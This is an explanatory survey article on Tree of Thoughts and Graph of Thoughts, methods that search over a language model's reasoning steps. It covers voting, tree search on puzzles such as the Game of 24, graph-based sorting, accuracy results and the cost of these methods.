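# Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts: search over chain-of-thought reasoning

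## Chain-of-thought prompting, voting and tree search before May 2023

Tree of Thoughts and Graph of Thoughts are methods for solving problems that a large language model often fails when it writes one answer straight through. In both, an ordinary program calls the model many times. The model proposes pieces of a solution, called thoughts, such as an equation, a word or a plan for an essay. The program keeps several partial solutions, scores them (usually by asking the same model under another prompt), and uses the scores to decide which to drop, extend or merge. Two papers independently proposed the tree in May 2023, and a third added the graph that August. All three built on two techniques from 2022, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency, and on the much older idea of problem solving as search.

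### How a language model writes

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. To produce a reply, the system picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The starting text is called the prompt, and it contains a question, perhaps with instructions and some worked examples. Each token the model writes becomes input for the later ones and is never erased. In *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024) blame this one-way process for the wrong answers that models give to elaborate tasks in a single reply.

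There are two common ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same reply. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. With sampling, one prompt can yield many different attempts at a problem.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

In 2022, people usually showed a model a task by putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt before the real question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added written reasoning between each example question and its answer. They wrote eight examples by hand and used them for most of their arithmetic tests. One test question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model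 answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT model and of Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters. Models with well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing. They wrote fluent but nonsensical chains, and often did worse than when they answered directly. The examples later turned out to be optional. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a simple instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also get a model to write a chain.

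Wei and colleagues found that writing out the steps helped only when the steps had content and came before the answer. To test whether a longer reply helps simply by giving the model more computation before it answers, they had the model write a row of dots, as many as the needed equation had characters. Accuracy was about the same as without a chain of thought. They also put the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the examples merely helped the model retrieve relevant knowledge, and this did no better.

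The same dependence means that one mistake can make the final answer wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that led to wrong answers and judged 46% of them almost correct, apart from an arithmetic error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. Chain-of-thought prompting provides no way to return to the line where the mistake occurred.

### Self-consistency, or voting over chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, addressed such mistakes by sampling many chains for the same question. Their program takes only the final answer from each chain and returns the most common one. The method relies on the assumption that sound chains reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while faulty chains reach different answers.

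In one example from the self-consistency paper, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, while two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Taking a majority vote over 40 sampled chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten chains.

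Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the chain. With the plain probability of the whole chain, accuracy on GSM8K was only 59.9%. Adjusting the probability for the chain's length gave 74.1%, almost the same as a simple count, because the adjusted probabilities were close together and barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. A method that uses the model to judge its own work therefore needs a different way to obtain that judgement.

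The arithmetic of voting is simple when a question has two possible answers. Suppose each chain is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Five chains give a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

If each chain is right 60% of the time, voting raises accuracy to 68% with five votes and about 85% with 25. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so if each chain is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 32% with five votes and about 15% with 25.

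When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than any single wrong answer. Given enough samples, a model that is right 30% of the time will win the vote if its errors are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, but will lose it if one wrong answer turns up 35% of the time. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, use this comparison to define easy and hard questions for voting.

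Real test sets mix the two kinds of question, so adding votes can first raise accuracy and then lower it. If a model gets half of a set of two-answer questions right 80% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, a single chain scores 62.5% on average. The score rises to about 68% with nine votes, then falls towards 50% as more are added, because the easy half has little left to gain while the hard half keeps getting worse. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions.

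Voting also requires answers that a program can match with each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for essays, because two essays almost never match word for word and so can't be counted as votes for the same answer.

### Best of k

A more generous way to score repeated sampling is to draw k answers and count the problem as solved if any one of them is right. If each try succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

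1 - (1 - p)^k

If a chain is right 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of five tries is right is 92%, compared with 32% for a vote of five. But someone or something has to recognise the right answer among the five. Some tasks have an exact checker, which is ordinary code, such as a proof checker, that decides without error whether an answer obeys the rules. Without such a checker, best of k is an upper limit on what a system could achieve.

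That limit can be far above what selection methods achieve in practice. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best result from voting or from a separate model trained to score answers rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap persists in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), where a right answer was among 16 samples for 68.93% of a set of hard problems, and the selection method found it for about 38%.

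The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p across problems gives figures that are too high. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measures the gap on the Llama samples. The model solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would mean 96% after ten tries if all problems were equally hard. The measured rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, and repeated attempts help little when p is close to zero.

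An imperfect checker also limits accuracy. Suppose that one sample in ten is right, and that a checker passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of every 100 samples, it passes nine right answers and nine wrong ones. A system that picks at random among the passed answers can't get above 50% accuracy, however many samples it draws. Iyengar derives the general rule that success levels off at the share of passed answers that are correct.

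### Search, and the Game of 24

Voting and best of k start every chain from the beginning and evaluate only its end. The alternative is to evaluate unfinished solutions and decide which to develop further. The ideas behind this approach date from the beginning of artificial intelligence.

Newell and Simon (1956), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, described a program that looked for proofs in symbolic logic. Two years later, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, offered it as a model of how people solve problems by generating possibilities and evaluating partial solutions. They gave the program the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. They estimated that their main exhaustive search method would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the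 program proved in minutes. The program was faster because it used heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising directions but are not guaranteed to be right.

The Game of 24 shows how this works on a small scale. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, one of the two papers of May 2023, used it as a test, and much later work followed them. The player gets four numbers and must combine them into 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution goes:

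- 13 - 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 - 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

In search terms, a state is a partial solution, which here means the numbers still available and the equations that led to them. A move replaces two numbers with one. The starting numbers are the root of a tree, each move is a branch, and every complete path is three moves long.

Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows up to six results: the sum, the product, two differences and two quotients, depending on the order. So there are at most 36 first moves. The three numbers left form three pairs and allow at most 18 moves, and the last two numbers allow at most 6. The tree therefore has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete paths. Many of them lead to the same numbers. For example, 4 + 9 followed by 10 + 13 leaves the same two numbers as doing the sums in the reverse order.

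Some first moves make 24 unreachable. A player who opens with 4 + 9 = 13 is left with 10, 13 and 13, which can't be combined to make 24. Dropping that state, and the 108 paths below it, is called pruning. With chain-of-thought prompting, a model that opens with the same equation can no longer reach 24 but still writes two more equations.

Programs can search the tree in different orders. Depth-first search follows the most promising move downwards until it succeeds or fails. If it opened with 4 + 9, it would run out of options below, return to the original four numbers (backtracking) and try another first move, such as 13 - 9. Breadth-first search goes down one level at a time. The version relevant here, elsewhere called beam search, extends all the states it has kept by one move and then keeps only the best b of the results. With b = 5, it examines at most 36 states after the first move,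 90 after the second and 30 after the third, for a total of 156, compared with 4,572 in the full tree.

Both savings depend on the evaluator, which judges how promising a state is. For the Game of 24, a crude heuristic might favour states containing divisors of 24, such as 4 and 6. If the evaluator is too harsh, it prunes the only path to a solution, and breadth-first search never recovers it. If it's too lenient, the search explores dead ends such as 10, 13 and 13.

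Ordinary code can solve the Game of 24 without a heuristic by trying all 3,888 paths in a fraction of a second, so a high score doesn't show that anyone needs a language model to play it. The puzzle is useful because researchers know exactly which states can no longer lead to 24, and can see how well a model proposes moves and judges positions. Checking an answer takes one line of code, so a real system could use best of k here. Voting is at a disadvantage because a program that compares answers as text counts (13 - 9) × (10 - 4) and (10 - 4) × (13 - 9) as different answers, though both are right.

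### Counting the cost

All of these methods buy accuracy with extra computation, so a comparison between them has to say how much each one used. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the price of a request as

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

Yao and colleagues report that 100 chains of thought for one Game of 24 puzzle took about 2,200 input tokens and 6,700 output tokens. At GPT-4's August 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, that comes to about $0.47, including $0.40 for output.

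The input is so cheap there because the user pays for the prompt only once when sampling several chains in a single request, though each reply is charged separately. Search benefits less from this discount because each call concerns a different partial solution and has to include the instructions and worked examples again, even when the reply is a single equation or a one-word verdict. If each of 100 calls sent a 400-token prompt, the input would total 40,000 tokens and cost $1.20, three times the price of the output above. Caching, which stores the model's processing of a repeated opening for reuse, recovers part of this cost.

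Counting calls instead of tokens hides differences in the length of each call. Wang, Jain and colleagues built a method to demonstrate this and ran it with GPT-3.5 on MATH problems. It appeared to beat self-consistency when they compared the two by number of calls, but it never did when they compared them by number of tokens, because each of its calls was much longer.

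## May 2023: two papers propose a tree of thoughts

The two papers appeared within days of each other in May 2023, under almost the same name. They differ mainly in how the program judges a partial solution. One uses ordinary code to check whether the partial solution breaks a rule, while the other has the language model estimate whether it can still lead to a full solution.

### Long's Sudoku solver

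Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, traced the failures of language models on long problems to two causes. A model doesn't check each step as it writes, so a small error can grow, and it can't go back to change a step. Long therefore surrounded the model with four pieces of software: a prompter, a checker, a memory and a controller. On a Sudoku puzzle, they work in rounds:

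1. The prompter sends the model the puzzle and the partly filled board, and requests only the next step, in a format that code can read.
2. The checker tests whether the new board breaks a rule. If the board is full and valid, the program stops.
3. The memory stores the board in a search tree.
4. The controller continues from the new board or returns to the one before it. It goes back if the checker has rejected the board, or if the program has tried more than five continuations from it without success.

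The program stops if it has not found a solution after 100 rounds. It performs a depth-first search in which the model generates the moves and an exact checker prunes the illegal ones.

Long tested the system with GPT-3.5 on ten Sudoku puzzles at each of three sizes: 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5. The puzzles used only Sudoku's row and column rules, so each row and column of a 4×4 grid had to contain the numbers 1 to 4. The system solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of the 4×4 puzzles and eight of the 5×5 puzzles. The better of the prompts with worked examples solved nine of the 3×3 puzzles, but such prompts solved only about half of the puzzles at the two larger sizes.

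This is weak evidence that the tree itself helped, because the system had up to 100 rounds and an exact checker, and the prompted baselines had neither. Long did not test a baseline that sampled complete grids until the checker accepted one, which might have worked well on puzzles this small. Under these rules, there are only 12 ways to fill an empty 3×3 grid and 576 ways to fill an empty 4×4 grid.

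In all three failures the program ran out of rounds. Long suspected this was because the controller could not tell whether a legal board was still solvable. Suppose the top row of a 3×3 grid starts 1, 2 and the second row ends in 3. No number repeats in any row or column, but the last cell of the top row needs a 3, and its column already has one. The checker accepts this board, and the search wastes rounds on it. Long proposed replacing the fixed backtracking rules with a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that would use the recent boards to choose how far back to go. The paper describes the network and its training procedure but doesn't test them.

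### Four design choices

Yao and colleagues had the language model look for such dead ends. Their method requires four choices for each task, beginning with what counts as one thought. A thought has to be small enough for the model to produce several good candidates, and large enough for it to judge whether they help. A thought was one equation in the Game of 24, one word in a crossword and a whole plan in creative writing.

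The next choice is how to generate candidates. The program can sample several thoughts independently from the same prompt, which gives enough variety when each thought is a paragraph or a plan. When thoughts are short, independent samples often repeat each other, so the program instead asks the model for a list of different thoughts in one reply.

To evaluate the states, the program can have the model score each one separately or compare several and vote for the best. Voting suits qualities such as coherence, which are easier to compare than to score.

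The last choice is the search algorithm. Breadth-first search works as in the previous section. At each step, the model generates up to k next thoughts for every state the program has kept and evaluates all the resulting candidates, and the program keeps the best b. After the last step, the model writes an answer from the highest-scoring state. The other algorithm, depth-first search, appears below with the crosswords.

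### The search on 4, 9, 10 and 13

Yao (2023), in *tree of thought llm*, published the prompts and code, which show how the search works on a single puzzle. For the Game of 24, the generator's prompt contains one example, a list of eight possible equations for 2, 8, 8 and 14, followed by the numbers now available. Suppose that the model replies to 4, 9, 10 and 13 with these eight equations:

| Equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
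|---|---|---|
| 13 - 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 - 4) × 4 |
| 10 - 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 - 9) × 6 |
| 13 - 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes: (9 - 3) × 4 |
| 10 - 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | No |
| 9 - 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
| 13 - 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | No |

To evaluate a state, the program gives the model only the remaining numbers. The model tries a few calculations and labels the state "sure", "maybe" ("likely" in the published prompt) or "impossible". The program samples three judgements for each state, scores each "sure" as 20, each "maybe" as 1 and each "impossible" as 0.001, and adds the scores. A state with one "sure" and two "impossible" judgements therefore scores higher than a state with three "maybes".

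"Maybe" means that the model found no solution but the numbers look about the right size, so a solution may or may not exist. Of the two worked examples with this label in the prompt, 5, 6 and 6 can make 24 (5 × 6 - 6), but 5, 7 and 8 can't.

If the model labels all eight states correctly, the first three score 60 each and the other five score 0.003 each. With b = 5, the program keeps the three good states and two dead ends, because it selects by rank and has no minimum score.

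At the second step, the model proposes equations for all five states. The good states can all lead to 4 and 6, through 10 - 4 = 6, 13 - 9 = 4 or 9 - 3 = 6. Those three paths get the same high score and take up three of the five places. The third step gives 4 × 6 = 24. In the fourth step, the model rewrites the equations as one expression, such as (13 - 9) × (10 - 4), and the evaluator judges whether it is correct.

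This puzzle was the last of the 100 in the test, and it also appears among the worked examples in the prompts. The overlap can change a method's score by at most one percentage point.

### Results on the Game of 24

The 100 puzzles came from a list that ranks them by how long human players took, and occupied places 901 to 1,000. Players had solved each of them in 75% to 95% of attempts. GPT-4 did far worse when it wrote its answer straight through:

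| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4% |
| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, b = 1 | 45% |
| Tree, b = 5 | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation. The tree lets the model compare first equations before it commits to one. That accounts for much of the gain, since the search solved 45% of the problems even when it kept only one state at each step.

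The chains succeeded much more often on some puzzles than on others. If each chain had a 4% chance on every puzzle, taking the best of 100 would solve 98% of them, but it solved only 49%. On many of the puzzles, GPT-4's chains must have almost never succeeded.

It is unclear whether the 74% counts puzzles where the highest-scoring final state was right, or puzzles where any of the five final states was. The search in the paper's pseudocode returns only the highest-scoring one, but the search function that Yao published returns all five. If any right answer among the five was enough, the tree had an advantage over the methods that gave a single answer. The comparison with best of 100 is safer, because that method also had an exact checker to pick out a right answer, and had more answers to pick from. The 45% is unaffected, because with b = 1 there is only one final state.

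The figure also varies between runs. Yao reports that the original experiment ran in a notebook and that a rerun with the published code solved 69%. Chance could easily account for a five-point gap between two runs on 100 puzzles.

To find out which part of the system mattered more, Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time:

| Generator | Evaluator | Puzzles solved |
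|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Weakening the evaluator lowered the score by 10 points, while weakening the generator lowered it by 43. On this task, the search depended mainly on the generator proposing a useful equation, because the evaluator can only choose among the equations it is given.

### What a puzzle cost

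Yao and colleagues put the cost of the tree at $0.74 per puzzle, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains. They list 5,500 output tokens and 1,400 input tokens for the tree. At the GPT-4 prices in the previous section, that comes to

5.5 × $0.06 + 1.4 × $0.03 ≈ $0.37

which is half the stated cost. The same calculation reproduces their figure for the 100 chains, so the prices are right. A total of $0.74 would require nearly 14,000 input tokens, which suggests that the printed count is too small by a factor of ten.

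The design of the search supports the larger number. Each time the evaluator judges a set of remaining numbers, its prompt includes eight worked examples totaling several hundred tokens, so 1,400 tokens would cover only a few calls. The eight equations in the table above would already require eight calls. If $0.74 is correct, the tree solved 1.5 times as many puzzles as best of 100, at about 1.6 times the cost.

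### Creative writing

For the second task, GPT-4 received four unrelated sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of those sentences. The tree was two steps deep. The model sampled five plans and voted five times on which was best, then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. Each passage cost about $0.30, according to a comment in Yao's scripts.

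Coherence can't be checked exactly, so Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the passages from 1 to 10. Over 100 tasks, direct answers averaged 6.19, passages written after a single plan averaged 6.93, and the tree's passages averaged 7.56. Some of the authors also compared the tree's passages with the single-plan passages, without knowing which method had produced each. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the single-plan passage in 21, and found the other 38 pairs similar.

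The human comparison matters because GPT-4 wrote, voted on and graded the passages, and may have favoured the same features each time. But the human judges were the method's inventors, and even they saw no clear difference in more than a third of the pairs.

A simpler method scored slightly higher than the tree. The model wrote a passage directly and then revised it several times, which raised GPT-4's average grade for the passages from 6.19 to 7.67. Revising the tree's passages in the same way raised their average to 7.91. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that this kind of writing needs branching. On the Game of 24, however, up to ten revisions of a direct answer solved only 27% of puzzles, even though the model was told after each attempt whether its answer was right.

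### Crosswords and depth-first search

The third task was to fill 5×5 crosswords from five horizontal and five vertical clues. A solution can take ten steps, so Yao and colleagues used depth-first search:

1. The model proposes words for the remaining clues and gives its confidence in each. The program converts the confidence levels to numbers and ranks the words.
2. The program enters the top word. The model then judges, for each clue with at least two letters in place, whether some word could still fit.
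3. If the model labels any clue "impossible", the program prunes the state. Otherwise it goes on from there in the same way.
4. When a state has no promising continuation left, the program backtracks and tries the next word on the earlier list.

The search stopped after 100 steps and returned the board with the most words filled in. Across 20 puzzles, it got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles completely. Direct answers got 14% of the words right, and chains of thought got 15.6%.

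Without backtracking, the program could only fill in or overwrite words as it went, and the share of correct words fell to 20%. Without pruning but with backtracking, the share was 41.5%. Each of these reduced versions solved one puzzle.

Pruning also made the search miss some solutions. The search without pruning reached the correct board in four puzzles, including three that the full system had failed to solve, but returned only one of those four boards. GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct entries because it didn't recognize the rare and obsolete words in the crosswords. For example, it judged "agend", an old form of "agendum", to be a misspelling of "agenda".

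Choosing the final board was another weak point. The full search reached the correct board in seven puzzles but returned it in only four. An exact checker could have recovered the other three, but it would have needed the answers to the crossword.

### Ordinary questions

Yao and colleagues picked these three tasks because they were hard for GPT-4. They also tried a generic tree on 100 questions each from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The model sampled five strategies, voted for one, wrote five solutions that followed it and voted again.

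Accuracy rose from 86% with a chain of thought to 90% with a tree of thoughts on GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. The GSM8K gain is small enough to be chance, and the StrategyQA gain is a single question. GPT-4 already answered most of these questions correctly with one chain, so there was little room for search to improve the results.

### The method as classical heuristic search

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, May 2026) restated the method in vocabulary that search researchers had used for decades. A state is the problem followed by a sequence of thoughts. A successor function takes a state and returns the states that extend it by one thought, and a goal test checks whether a state is a solution. In these terms, the Game of 24 search is a beam search, and the crossword search is a depth-first search that prunes states below a threshold.

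Classical algorithms often rank states by

f = g + h

where g is the cost of the path so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates that cost, the algorithm A* can guarantee that the first solution it finds is a cheapest one.

Tree of Thoughts has no such guarantee. Its evaluator estimates the chance of success, which can't sensibly be added to a cost because a high chance is good and a high cost is bad. Sharon notes that taking the negative logarithm turns the chance into a kind of cost, so 0.9 becomes about 0.1 and 0.1 becomes about 2.3. But the result is still a model's estimate, which may be too high or too low. In every implementation Sharon surveyed, any such estimate came from a learned model, not from a calculation based on the rules of the task. Sharon points to recent work in which language models wrote the heuristic as code, which a search could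 then run without calling the model at each state.

Two further differences complicate the use of classical algorithms. A language model may propose different thoughts each time it is given the same state, while most proofs that a search will find a solution assume a fixed list of moves. And because a state includes its whole history, a tree treats different routes to the same position as separate states. In the Game of 24, a program can recognise that the three routes to 4 and 6 reach the same position by comparing the numbers left. In general, two differently worded passages may express the same partial solution, and Sharon lists recognising such cases as an open problem.

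## August 2023: Graph of Thoughts adds the merging of partial results

In a tree, every thought continues exactly one earlier thought. If one branch has a good opening for an essay and another has a good ending, no thought can build on both. Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *Graph of Thoughts* by letting the model merge several thoughts into one. They tested the method on tasks that split into parts, such as sorting a long list.

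### Thoughts with more than one parent

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). In Graph of Thoughts, each vertex is a thought, and a directed edge from one thought to another means that the program gave the model the first thought to use in writing the second.

In their later survey, *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, Besta and colleagues classify prompting methods by the shape the thoughts form. A chain of thought is a single line, and self-consistency is several lines from the same starting point. In a tree, a thought can have many successors but only one parent. A graph also allows several parents. The survey compares this to dynamic programming, in which a program solves small subproblems and combines their answers.

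The formal model in *Graph of Thoughts* has four parts:

- The graph holds the thoughts and their dependencies.
- The transformations change the graph, usually by adding thoughts and edges.
- The evaluator scores a thought. It can use the whole graph, because some scores depend on how a thought compares with others.
- The ranking function returns a chosen number of the best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

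Graph of Thoughts defines three main transformations. Generating takes one thought v and adds k new ones, with an edge from v to each. Refining rewrites a thought v and adds an edge from v to itself. Aggregating, the only transformation that gives a thought more than one parent, takes several thoughts v₁, ..., vₖ and adds a single new thought v⁺, with an edge from each of them to v⁺.

A person decides beforehand which operations the program will run and in what order. Besta and colleagues call this plan the Graph of Operations. A separate record, the Graph Reasoning State, stores the thoughts and their scores during the run. The scores determine which thoughts the program keeps, but they can't change the plan.

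### Sorting by splitting and merging

GPT-3.5 often failed to sort long lists of digits because it dropped some repeated digits or added extra ones. The plan for this task follows merge sort, a textbook algorithm. For the list 3, 1, 3, 0, it would go like this:

1. The model splits the list into 3, 1 and 3, 0.
2. It sorts each part several times, and the program keeps the best attempt at each: 1, 3 and 0, 3.
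3. It merges these two lists several times. If it writes 0, 1, 3 once and 0, 1, 3, 3 once, the program keeps the second.

To compare attempts, the program computes

error = X + Y

where X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. To get Y, it takes the difference between the number of copies in the input and in the output for each digit from 0 to 9, and adds up the differences. The output 0, 1, 3 has no pair in the wrong order, so X = 0. It has one 3 where the input has two, so Y = 1 and the error is 1. The unsorted list 3, 1, 3, 0 has an error of 2, because 3 comes before 1 and 3 comes before 0.

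The error is zero only if the list is sorted correctly. Code can compute it from the input and output without an answer key, so the program can check its results exactly at every step.

Besta and colleagues printed a complete run of sorting 32 numbers, which shows how much depends on the checker. The model sorted each half of the list five times. For each half, one attempt was right and the other four gave the same list with a number missing, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong list both times. The model then merged the two correct halves ten times and made at least one mistake every time. The best merge was missing only one number, a 1. Of ten attempts to repair it, one was correct and the others had between one and ten errors.

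### Results on four tasks

Besta and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 inputs for most tasks and 50 for document merging. They compared the graph with two trees, one that made more attempts at each level and one that had more levels but usually cost less.

On lists of 128 numbers, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the wider tree's, and the graph cost over 31% less. Its advantage over the cheaper tree grew with list length, from negligible for 32 numbers to about 61% for 64 and about 69% for 128. On lists of 64 numbers, the graph's median error was about 65% lower than that of a single chain of thought, but the graph cost far more.

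The other three tasks also split into parts, and Besta and colleagues report better results than with either tree on all of them:

- For set intersection, the model had to find the numbers that two sets share. It split the second set, compared each part with the first set and joined the results.
- For keyword counting, it counted how often a text named each country. It counted in separate passages and added up the counts.
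- For document merging, it combined several overlapping non-disclosure agreements. The model graded each result from 0 to 10 for lack of repetition and for information kept, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two grades. This mean stays close to the lower grade, so 10 and 2 give 3.3.

The error scores for set intersection and keyword counting compare an attempt with the correct answer. In set intersection, the program used this score to choose which attempts to keep, so it had to compute the answer it was requesting from the model. A user with a task that code can't solve would have to use a less reliable evaluator.

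Besta and colleagues also ran self-consistency but left out the results, which they said added no relevant insight. They describe self-consistency as returning the chain with the best score, whereas the original method chooses the answer by vote. If it worked as they describe, the missing results would have shown how well repeated sampling with a checker performs without a tree or a graph.

### Latency and volume

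Besta and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for graphs. They define latency as the number of steps from the first thought to the final one, and volume as the number of earlier thoughts from which a path of edges leads to the final one. Their ideal graph is a tree that branches out and then merges back through a mirror image of itself. For 46 thoughts, the definitions give:

| Structure | Latency | Volume |
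|---|---|---|
| One chain | 45 | 45 |
| Five separate chains | 9 | 9 |
| Tree with two branches at each thought | 5 | 5 |
| The same kind of tree, merged back | 8 | 45 |

For N thoughts and k branches, latency and volume are both N in a single chain, N/k in k separate chains, and about logₖ N in a tree. The merged graph has the tree's low latency, up to a constant factor, and the chain's high volume.

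Volume counts the thoughts that could have influenced the result, whether or not the model used their contents. A merge can drop a number, as all ten merges in the printed run did. The ideal graph also keeps every thought, while the sorting program keeps only the best attempt at each step. In the printed run, 26 of the 31 replies were rejected attempts with no path to the final list.

### How much of the gain comes from the plan

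The graph in the sorting task followed a merge sort that a person had designed, so the result does not show that graphs are better than trees in general. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, reran the task with GPT-3.5 on 50 lists of 128 numbers. In the tree, the model sorted the whole list 20 times, the program kept the best attempt, and the model then tried to repair it in four rounds of 20 attempts. In the graph, the model sorted eight sublists of 16 numbers, with five attempts at each, and merged them in pairs, with ten attempts at each merge.

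The tree averaged 18.4 mistakes at 15.9 cents per list, and the graph averaged 12.7 mistakes at 5.0 cents. Most of the saving comes from working on shorter lists. The tree's 100 replies contain about 12,800 numbers, while the graph's replies contain about 4,700, because most of the graph's attempts cover only part of the list.

Besta and colleagues present this as the purpose of the method. They recommend it for tasks that divide naturally into smaller ones, and advise splitting a task until the model can usually solve each piece with a single prompt. A graph suits such tasks because a tree has no operation for putting the pieces back together. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of working on short lists from the benefit of having a model merge them. A useful control would have the model sort the same short lists and ordinary code merge them.

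Some evidence suggests that merging was a weak step. When Fricke and colleagues tuned the graph automatically, the best settings cut the attempts at sorting each short list from five to two, raised the attempts at each merge from 10 to 13, and added a second round of repairs. Average mistakes fell only slightly, to 12.1. In *ARIES*, Gimenes, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the steps separately on lists of 32 numbers and found that merges succeeded 60% of the time and repairs only 12%. In set intersection, where merging means appending one list to another, merges always succeeded.

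### Plans that change during the run

A fixed plan also has to suit every input, and someone has to write a new one for each kind of task. Framework of Thoughts is software for building chains, trees and graphs whose plans can change while they run. An operation can add or remove later steps that depend only on it. It can't alter finished steps, or steps that also depend on another branch, because two branches might then make conflicting changes.

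The software also runs independent steps at the same time and stores the results of calls for reuse. On six combinations of method and task, this made runs 1.9 to 35.4 times faster than running every call in sequence, averaging 10.7. Sorting with the graph took 30 seconds instead of 259. Reusing stored results cut the cost of the Game of 24 by 46% but saved nothing on sorting, where no calls repeated.

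These figures measure efficiency, and the Graph of Thoughts plan stayed fixed in all of the tests. Gimenes and colleagues tested whether a model could choose the plan itself. After each operation, Llama-3.1-405B received a description of the graph and chose what to do next, by a vote of five replies. They compared this with a single direct answer and with three fixed plans, which they had tuned to balance accuracy against the number of calls:

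| Task | Direct answer | Fixed plans | Plan chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 32 numbers, average error | 0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.22 |
| Sorting 64 numbers, average error | 5.07 | 2.22–3.46 | 9.15 |
| Sorting 128 numbers, average error | 12.75 | 12.65–18.65 | 32.74 |
| HumanEval programming problems solved | 77.4% | 60.1–67.5% | 89.0% |

The model chose well when a task needed few merges and badly when it needed many. On programming, it could also use test results to repair failed code, which isn't possible with a single answer. The fixed plans did worse than one direct answer on programming, and the best of them only matched it on 128 numbers. The large advantage that Besta and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 may therefore not hold for stronger models.

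### Graphs, trees and chains on the same tasks

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything of Thoughts*, compared the methods on puzzles that don't divide neatly into parts. Besides the Game of 24, they used the 8-Puzzle, which involves sliding numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid, and the Pocket Cube, a 2×2×2 version of Rubik's Cube. With GPT-4, the success rates and average numbers of calls were:

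| Puzzle | Tree, b = 1 | Tree, b = 3 | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 34% (24 calls) | 61% (40 calls) | 11% (7 calls) |
| 8-Puzzle | 3% (27 calls) | 13% (54 calls) | 3% (19 calls) |
| Pocket Cube | 11% (16 calls) | 20% (57 calls) | 18% (9 calls) |

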